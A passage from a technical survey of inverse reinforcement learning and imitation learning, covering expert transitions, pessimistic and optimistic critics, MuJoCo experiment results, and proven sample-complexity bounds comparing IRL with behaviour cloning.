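Each iteration used 5,000 steps to train the policy and another 10,000 to collect trajectories for the reward update, so the total number of steps on Hopper fell from 1.9 million to about 105,000. On HalfCheetah, the expert transitions gave almost no speed-up and the targets gave about a twofold one. At 90 per cent of expert performance, the speed-up on HalfCheetah was 1.8-fold. On Hopper, the full method reached that level in 19 iterations, while unmodified SAC did not reach it in 200.

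Varying the proportion of expert data between 25 and 75 per cent made little difference. With only expert data, results got worse, because nothing in the batches lowered the value of other behaviour. The two changes also helped f-IRL in most tests. The exception was Walker with one of f-IRL's three divergences, where the modified targets improved the divergence but not the return.

Wu and Choudhury checked that the learner wasn't just cloning the expert. They used a small tree in which a random action replaced the chosen one 20 per cent of the time and the agent could move back up after a wrong move. The clone had not learned what to do off the expert's path, while the learner with expert transitions got back to it and earned more reward.

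### Pessimism about unfamiliar actions

Even when expert transitions show the learner where the reward is, it may still explore elsewhere. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) explain why in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, again using the tree example. Even if the reward is high along the leftmost path and low everywhere else, an ordinary critic won't necessarily assign low values to untried branches. The learner may therefore have to try them all before it settles on the path the expert transitions had already shown it.

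Offline reinforcement learning algorithms address this by avoiding or undervaluing actions that the data doesn't cover, because they learn from a fixed dataset and can't test their estimates. In the tree, a pessimistic critic gives every untried branch the lowest possible value, and the learner goes left immediately. Wu and colleagues use such algorithms as the inner loop of IRL, but let the learner keep collecting data so that it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

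They tried four algorithms on MuJoCo with about 64 demonstrations. One was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which BiCQL-ML also uses. LB-SAC takes a low estimate from a group of critics. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) learn mainly from actions in the data. The baseline was SAC with expert transitions in its buffer. These are the iterations needed before the policy held 90 per cent of expert performance for five iterations in a row:

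| Inner loop | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with expert transitions | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

Most pessimistic versions were faster, some by a factor of ten or more. But IQL and LB-SAC were slower than SAC on HalfCheetah, and AWAC's small lead on Hopper is well within the spread of its runs. Each average covers only three or four seeds. Wu and colleagues also adjusted the learning rates of the offline algorithms to each task, while SAC used the same rate throughout, so part of the improvement may come from tuning.

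The result is clearer on a small ant maze, where the version with CQL reached 97 per cent of expert performance, against 74 per cent for cloning and 21 per cent for SAC with expert transitions. On HalfCheetah with a 1 per cent chance of a random action, the CQL version reached 107 per cent, SAC 100 and cloning 78. CQL's pessimism therefore helped much more in the maze, where exploration was hard, than on HalfCheetah, where it was easy.

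Staying close to the data also has drawbacks. If the learner's body or sensors prevent it from following the expert, it may need a route that no demonstration shows, and Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether pessimism is right in that case. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) identifies another problem, in methods that train inside a learned model. A cautious policy rarely visits the states it would need to recover from, so the model never learns what happens there. The paper's method, RECON, adds a second policy, used only to visit task-relevant states that the model predicts poorly. Both policies share the model and the stored data, but only the cautious one runs after training. Given the same amount of environment interaction, RECON imitated better on simulated control and robot-arm tasks.

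### Optimism about unfamiliar actions

One can also improve the search itself. Entropy alone is a poor way to explore, even in small environments. Take a corridor with 20 positions, where one of four actions moves the agent forward and the other three send it to a dead end until the next episode. There are only 21 non-goal states, but a uniformly random policy gets through about once in 10¹² episodes. A learner that remembers which actions failed and prefers untried ones makes each of the 60 possible mistakes at most once, so it gets through by its 61st episode.

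Viel, Viano and Cevher (2025), in *IL-SOAR*, add this kind of preference to SAC. They train four critics on different parts of the data and add a bonus to the average estimated value that grows, up to a limit, with how much the critics' estimates differ. The estimates differ more where data is scarce, so the learner favors unfamiliar actions until it has tried them. Ordinary SAC is pessimistic instead, because it uses the smaller of two estimates.

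For finite environments, they prove that the interaction needed grows polynomially with the number of states, so the corridor needs only a polynomial amount. This doesn't help in the tree, where the number of states is exponential in the horizon. In experiments on four MuJoCo tasks with 16 demonstrations, adding optimism improved ML-IRL, CSIL and a version of f-IRL, and the new versions reached the baselines' best performance in about half the episodes. The limit on disagreement had to be tuned, with values from 0.1 to 100 depending on the task and method.

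Optimism and pessimism can both speed up the same inner loop, but they suit different information. Pessimism works when expert transitions are in the buffer and the learner only has to stay near them. Demonstrations that record states without actions can't supply complete transitions, so the learner has to discover how to reach those states. Viel and colleagues found gains in this state-only setting as well. Nobody has yet compared optimistic and pessimistic critics using the same demonstrations and reward update.

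Pretraining can also shorten the search. Cloning gives the learner a good initial policy, but training with an untrained reward can quickly make it worse, as happened when IQ-Learn started from a cloned policy and a random Q-function. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) therefore pretrains the reward together with the policy to reduce the environment interaction needed afterward.

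### What happens to the reward

A learner can match the expert without computing a soft-optimal policy, but the likelihood gradient for the reward is valid only if it has computed one. In the two-action example, the expert takes the first action 80 per cent of the time, and α = 1. Suppose the inner loop ignores the reward and always returns a perfect clone of the expert. The gap is then zero under every reward, so the loop satisfies the requirement of Ren and colleagues. The reward update, 0.8 − 0.8, is also zero. If θ, the estimated payoff of the first action, starts at −3, it stays there, and the algorithm finishes with perfect imitation and a reward that favours the other action. With a soft-optimal inner loop, the updates would have moved θ to 1.39.

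The remedies differ in how much they risk this:

| Change to the inner loop | Policy it aims for |
|---|---|
| MMDP and NRMM | One that competes with the expert |
| FILTER, with SAC | Soft-optimal, if the search covers enough states |
| Expert transitions in SAC's buffer, as in HyPE | Soft-optimal, if the search covers enough states |
| HyPER | One that competes with the expert, given an accurate model |
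| Expert actions in the value targets | Soft-optimal for values that are too high on demonstrated paths |
| Pessimistic critics | The best one under deliberately low values for unfamiliar actions |
| Optimistic critics | Soft-optimal, once the critics agree |

Restarts and expert transitions change where the data comes from, but not the soft Bellman equations, which apply to each state separately. With a table of values and enough data everywhere, SAC would reach the same soft-optimal policy with or without them. In practice, the learner stops much earlier and may never have tried behaviour far from the demonstrations, in which case the outer loop would not lower the reward there.

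Changes to the critic's targets distort the learned reward even if training runs to completion. When the policy's action is as good as the expert's, the soft maximum that Wu and Choudhury use adds a bonus of α log 2 to the value, and their experiments set α to 1 in this formula. If the bonus applied at every step of a long demonstrated path with γ = 0.99, it would add up to about 69. The learner would then stay on the path partly because of the bonus, so the learned reward would account for less of its behavior.

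A pessimistic critic has a similar effect. If it underestimates the value of the second action by 1 because few transitions contain that action, the learner matches the expert at θ = 0.39, and the outer loop stops there. Under that reward, a new learner with an ordinary critic would take the first action only 60 per cent of the time.

The experiments for these methods measured the return of the trained policy, so they can't show how large the distortion is in practice. Training a new soft-optimal policy on the final reward, as in the tests of TRIRL and AIRL, would show it. In a maze, the new policy would face the exploration problem again. Restarting from expert states is then the safest way to help it explore, because this changes neither the reward nor the value targets.

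## Proven bounds on demonstrations and interaction

Restarts, expert transitions and better exploration save environment steps, but the learner still needs recorded demonstrations. Theorists therefore count the number N of expert trajectories separately from the number K of episodes that the learner runs in the environment. They prove how fast the error falls as each number grows.

These theorems use three measures of error. The first is the divergence, usually KL, between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories. The second is the return gap, the expert's expected return minus the learner's under the true reward. The third is the regularised gap, which is defined on the min-max game between reward and policy, with the entropy term and reward penalty included. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply, so it is zero at the game's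 solution.

Ignoring constants, reducing an error to 0.01 takes on the order of 100 trajectories if the error falls as 1/N, and on the order of 10,000 if it falls as 1/√N.

The rate depends on the yardstick, however. Take the two-action example with an expert who chooses the first action 80 per cent of the time, and a learner that copies the frequency it sees in N demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Typical error in the frequency | Average KL divergence, roughly |
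|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.00005 |

If the first action has reward 1 and the second has reward 0, the error in return is the same size as the error in the first action's frequency. Both errors fall as 1/√N, while the learner's KL divergence falls as 1/N, because KL grows with the square of the frequency error when that error is small. A 1/N rate in KL and a 1/√N rate in return can therefore describe the same performance.

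### How curvature produces the faster rate

At α = 1, the min-max loss for this expert is log(1 + exp(θ)) − 0.8θ, which is convex and has its minimum at θ = 1.39. Suppose the demonstrations show the first action 84 per cent of the time. The learner then minimises this loss with an extra −0.04θ term, which moves the minimum to θ = 1.66. The true loss there is only 0.0056 above its minimum.

If the loss has curvature c near its minimum, adding a linear term with slope x moves the minimizer by about x/c, which raises the original loss by about x²/(2c). The slope is an average over N demonstrations and shrinks as 1/√N, so the increase in loss shrinks as 1/N. If the loss were flat near its minimum, the linear term could move θ to the edge of the reward class. The increase in loss would then be proportional to x, which gives the slower 1/√N rate.

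The curvature comes from the entropy term. In this example c is p(1 − p)/α, or 0.16. With more features and steps, the curvature in a given direction is the feature variance due to the learner's own choices, divided by α.

The loss resembles a bowl only near the minimum and may flatten further out. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the min-max loss is pseudo-self-concordant, meaning its curvature can change only gradually relative to its own size, so the loss cannot flatten suddenly. Moving the reward weights by a distance m changes the curvature by at most a factor of exp(Bm/α), where B limits how far the learner's choices can shift the features over a trajectory. In the example B is 1, so moving θ from 1.39 to 1.66 can change the curvature by at most a factor of 1.31. It actually falls from 0.160 to 0.134.

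### A 1/N rate for linear rewards

The theorem covers rewards of the form w · φ with d features and bounded weights, and allows continuous states and actions. The learner takes the reward that exactly minimises the min-max loss on N demonstrations and follows the soft-optimal policy for that reward. Once N passes a threshold, the learner's trajectory KL exceeds the best value in the reward class by an amount of order 1/N, with high probability. The squared error in the weights falls at the same rate when errors are weighted by the curvature in their direction. Earlier IRL bounds on the excess loss were of order 1/√N.

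If transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert exactly, the average KL divergence is about d/(2N) for large N, where d is the number of features and N is the number of demonstrations. With ten features and 500 demonstrations, it would be about 0.01.

The threshold can be high when the expert is nearly deterministic. With θ = 1.39 and α = 0.1, the expert takes the second action about once in a million episodes. Nobody can estimate the strength of the expert's preference before seeing the second action, so the theorem's threshold is on the order of a million. A second version of the theorem has no threshold, but its bound grows by a factor that depends on the size of the reward class divided by α.

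The expert doesn't have to be soft-optimal. Suppose the expert takes the first action 80 per cent of the time, but the reward class caps θ at 1. The best available policy then takes that action 73 per cent of the time, at a KL of 0.013 from the expert. With more demonstrations, the learner's KL approaches 0.013 at the fast rate but cannot fall below it. With continuous actions and a deterministic expert, the KL is infinite for every reward in the class, so the KL bound is useless.

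Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound. For any estimator, even one given the rough location of the true weights, there is an expert with weights in that neighbourhood for which the weighted squared error is at least a constant times αd/N in half of all datasets. This matches the rate of the upper bound under deterministic dynamics, up to logarithmic factors. The constant in the proof is only about 0.00014, so the lower bound gives little idea of how many demonstrations are needed.

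Random transitions can make the min-max method less efficient. Suppose a coin flip after the two-action choice changes the feature by +1 or −1, whatever the expert chose. The flip is unrelated to the expert's preference, but the min-max loss compares total features, so the variance of the demonstrations' average rises from 0.16/N to 1.16/N. The learner then needs about seven times as many demonstrations to reach the same KL divergence. A likelihood method would be unaffected by the flip, but because its loss is generally not convex when transitions are random, it is an open question whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

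The theorem gives no bound on the number of rounds, K, because it assumes the learner can solve the inner problem exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point to existing methods that make only small policy updates, for which the remaining optimisation error shrinks as 1/√K, much as in Renard and colleagues' analysis. At those rates, reaching an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 demonstrations and 10,000 rounds.

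### A fast rate in both budgets

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved a rate of 1/K + 1/N for the regularised gap. Their algorithm is called dually regularised adversarial imitation learning. It charges the policy α times its KL divergence from a reference policy, and charges the reward the mixture penalty λ(½E_E[r²] + ½E_π[r²]) that LS-IQ uses. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and episodes last T steps. Each of the K rounds has four parts:

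1. Refit the soft Q-function to all stored transitions.
2. Add a bonus to Q wherever the stored data leave its value uncertain, so that the learner explores.
3. Compute the policy from Q with the closed-form formula and run it for one episode.
4. Update the reward using the demonstrations and the new episode, with a limit on the change that tightens as data accumulate.

At the end, the learner keeps all K policies and draws one at random at the start of each episode. Running only one episode per reward update reduces interaction, but the full refit still requires the inner loop's computation.

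Without constants, logarithms and factors for the complexity of the function classes, the theorem bounds the regularised gap by

**T(1 + λ)²/λ · (1/N + 1/K) + T⁵(1 + λ/2)²/(αK).**

The reward penalty controls the first term, which covers errors from the finite set of demonstrations and from the noise in the learner's own episodes. Let D be the typical difference between two rewards on the expert's data. Sampling noise can distort the comparison between them by roughly D/√N, while the expert half of the penalty adds a curvature term of (λ/2)D². The net error is then at most

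D/√N − (λ/2)D² ≤ 1/(2λN),

whatever D is. Without the penalty, D can be as large as the reward class allows, and the error stays at order 1/√N. The full proof is harder because the learner uses the same demonstrations in every round, so each reward depends on the data that will judge it. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by proving the noise bound for all pairs of rewards at once, so the algorithm doesn't need fresh demonstrations.

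The KL term on the policy controls the remaining term, which comes from errors in Q. The soft policy's loss is quadratic in the error, so the planning part of the gap falls as 1/K. In the two-action problem with θ = 1 and α = 1, overestimating θ by 0.1 lowers the soft objective by about 0.001, and overestimating it by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.00001. An ordinary maximiser that picks the wrong action because of an error of 0.1 can lose the full 0.1.

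### What survives in ordinary return

A learner can have a regularised gap of zero and still not match the expert. In the two-action problem with α = λ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the exact solution of the regularised game takes the first action 60 per cent of the time, while the expert takes it 80 per cent of the time. If the first action has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, the return gap is 0.2, and no amount of data will reduce it.

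Zhou and colleagues don't convert their rate to the return gap. The following estimate is not in their paper, but it needs only their theorem and the definition of the gap. With a uniform reference policy, the entropy term can shift the objective by at most αT log |A|, and the reward penalty can shift it by at most λT. If the true reward belongs to the class, then

return gap ≤ regularised gap + αT log |A| + λT.

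To guarantee a return gap of ε, one can hold each of the three terms to ε/3. That makes α equal to ε/(3T log |A|) and λ equal to ε/(3T). Putting these values into the theorem gives, up to constants and logarithms in ε,

N of order T²/ε² and K of order T⁶ log |A|/ε².

A return gap ten times smaller thus requires a hundred times as many demonstrations and episodes. This is the ordinary 1/√N + 1/√K rate, so the whole gain in the rate is lost. The bound is also far too loose for planning an experiment. With ten steps, four actions and ε = 0.3, the planning term alone requires about 10⁸ episodes, before constant factors are included.

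Keeping λ fixed doesn't improve the rate in N, because the penalised game uses the squared mismatch between distributions. At λ = 1, two distributions that differ by 0.1 in total variation can have a regularised gap of only 0.01, so the learner has to make the regularised gap much smaller than the target return gap.

If the reference policy is a clone of the expert, the shift from the KL term is at most α times the KL divergence from expert to clone, so α can stay fixed when that divergence is small enough. The planning part of K then grows as 1/ε, although the reward part still grows as 1/ε². But a clone that close to the expert may already imitate it well enough.

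Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the return gap directly for linear rewards, again with an exact inner loop. Their bound is αT log |A| plus a term that falls as 1/√N, and it holds even at α = 0. Entropy therefore leaves this rate unchanged if α shrinks as 1/√N.

### Cloning, which needs no interaction

Behaviour cloning has K = 0, and the usual objection to it is that its errors compound over long episodes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, re-examined that objection for clones trained by maximum likelihood. If total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1 and the expert belongs to the policy class Π, the number of demonstrations for a return gap of ε is of order

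- log |Π| / ε for a deterministic expert, and
- σ² log |Π| / ε² for an expert who randomises, where σ² measures how much the expert's return varies.

The horizon doesn't appear explicitly, but it can enter through Π, because a class with a separate policy for every step has many more members. Foster and colleagues also prove lower bounds with the same dependence on ε.

Deterministic experts are easier to copy because the clone can err only in states missing from the demonstrations. In an environment with 100 states, the chance that a new expert episode includes a state missing from 1,000 demonstrations is at most 3.7 per cent, and this bound falls as 1/N. If the expert randomises, the clone must also estimate how often the expert takes each action, which reintroduces the 1/√N error. A soft-optimal expert always randomises, but if it is almost deterministic, σ² is small and the 1/√N term may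 hardly matter.

An apparent exception is a 2020 proof by Nived Rajaraman and colleagues that, for tabular problems, a clone's return gap falls as 1/N even when the expert randomises. Their result is about the gap averaged over possible datasets. In the two-action example, the observed frequency averages exactly 0.8 over datasets, so the average gap is zero. A learner with one set of 100 demonstrations is still typically off by 0.04.

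*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) shows that interaction can lower the bound on demonstrations. Its algorithm fits dynamics models to the learner's episodes, keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, and plans with the most favourable of these. It needs demonstrations of order σ² log |R|/ε², where R is the reward class, so log |R| replaces the log |Π| in the bound for cloning. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rewards and 10¹² candidate dynamics, and every combination gives a different policy. Then log |Π| is 34.5 and log |R| is 6.9, so the bound on demonstrations is five times smaller. The learner also needs episodes of order 1/ε² to learn the dynamics.

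Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on interaction. It contains a factor of exp(−N), where N is the number of demonstrations, and this factor is already about 0.00005 at ten demonstrations. The bound therefore establishes a need for interaction only when demonstrations are very scarce, which is consistent with behavioral cloning succeeding without interaction.

The two approaches look even more alike when measured by trajectory divergence. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare IRL over d reward features with cloning over d policy features, and both reach d/N when their classes contain the expert and the dynamics are deterministic. IRL has the advantage if a simple reward explains complicated behaviour, as when a driver makes many turns to reach one destination, while cloning does better if the behaviour follows a simple rule that no reward in the class would produce.

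IRL's advantage over cloning can be larger when actions are continuous. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2025 result by Max Simchowitz and colleagues showing that, in the worst case, the errors of cloning methods that produce smooth policies grow exponentially with the horizon. The direct return bound for IRL avoids this growth because the learner takes the dynamics into account when it computes its policy. However, this bound requires the true reward to lie in the reward class, whereas the cloning bounds hold for any reward with a bounded total.

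### Cloning first and computing the reward afterwards

A cloned policy can also be a starting point for recovering the reward. In an analysis first released in December 2025, Belomestny and colleagues fit a policy by maximum likelihood, take α log π as a first reward, and add the shaping term that minimizes the reward's mean square over the expert's visits. They assume one long recording of n steps instead of N separate trajectories. Neighbouring steps are correlated, so the effective sample size is about n divided by the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the state barely depends on where the process started. With a mixing time of 50, a recording of 10,000 steps is equivalent to about 200 independent observations.

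For a policy class that contains the expert and has a fixed number of parameters, both the KL error of the policy and the squared error of the reward fall as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The second step is an orthogonal projection, which can't enlarge an error when it is weighted by the expert's visits. This avoids the factor of 1/(1 − γ) in GenPQR's error bound, but it requires knowing the dynamics exactly. If the learner approximates them, an error in the dynamics can be multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ) in the reward, which is a factor of 198 at γ = 0.99.

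The rate is slower if Q is known only to be a smooth function of the state. With d state coordinates and smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives), the squared reward error falls as n^(−2s/(2s + d)), again up to logarithms. A lower bound for rewards with a fixed shaping term has the same exponent. For s = 2, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data with two coordinates and 10,000 times as much with twelve. These bounds apply only to the least-squares reward, and they give little weight to states the expert rarely visits.

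### Assumptions, yardsticks and rates

The rates below leave out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the function classes.

| Result | Main assumptions | Yardstick | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, divergence | Linear rewards, exact inner loop, N above a threshold | Trajectory KL above the best in the class | 1/N |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, return | True reward in the linear class, exact inner loop | Return gap | 1/√N, plus a bias proportional to α |
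| Zhou and colleagues | Convex reward class, Q-functions rich enough for every regression target, α and λ fixed | Regularised gap | 1/N + 1/K |
| The same theorem, converted as above | Also the true reward in the class, with α and λ shrinking alongside the target error | Return gap | 1/√N + 1/√K |
| Li and colleagues | True reward and dynamics in the chosen classes | Return gap | 1/√N + 1/√K, faster if returns vary little |
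| Foster and colleagues, deterministic expert | Expert in the policy class | Return gap | 1/N with K = 0 |
| Foster and colleagues, random expert | Expert in the policy class | Return gap | 1/√N with K = 0 |
| Belomestny and colleagues, fixed number of parameters | Soft-optimal expert in the policy class, one recording of n steps, known dynamics | Squared error in the least-squares reward | 1/n |
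| Belomestny and colleagues, smooth Q | Soft-optimal expert, one recording of n steps, known dynamics | Squared error in the least-squares reward | n^(−2s/(2s + d)) |
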